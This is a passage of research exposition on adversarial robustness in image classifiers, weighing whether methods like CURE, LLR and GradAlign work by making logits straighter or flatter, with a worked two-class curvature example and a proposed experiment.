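Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that it does, since CURE penalises only curvature but achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training. However, CURE acts on the loss, which the softmax can bend even if the logits are exactly linear. With two classes, the slope of the loss is a·q, where q is the probability of the wrong class and a is the constant rate at which the perturbation shrinks the gap between the logits. Since q rises along the way, the loss also has a curvature of

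```
a² · q · (1 - q)
```

A network can therefore reduce the curvature of its loss by making its logits less steep. Suppose it gives the right class a probability of 95 per cent, and a perturbation lowers that to 50 per cent. The loss is then 0.49 above a linear extrapolation from the original input. If the logits were a tenth as steep, the same perturbation would leave the loss only 0.002 above the extrapolation.

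Qin and colleagues prove a similar relationship for any number of classes if the network's own curvature is small. They also trained a network without LLR's slope term, and it was still 44.5 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. The success of LLR and CURE therefore doesn't show whether robustness comes from straighter logits or flatter ones.

GradAlign separates linearity from flatness better, because it ignores the length of the gradient. With two classes and linear logits, its penalty is zero however steep the logits are, so it doesn't push the network to become flatter. Training on FGSM examples does that, and GradAlign keeps those examples close to the worst case by making the network more linear. Training on these more accurate attacks makes the network robust.

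Experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Linearity also doesn't guarantee robustness, since the exactly linear softmax classifier from 2014 misclassified almost every digit perturbed with FGSM.

The most likely explanation is that adversarial training reduces the slope of the logits, which also reduces the curvature of the loss, and that a straighter loss makes the training attacks more accurate. Researchers could measure how much linearity alone contributes by training only on clean images and penalising the bending of the logits while holding their slope at the image fixed.
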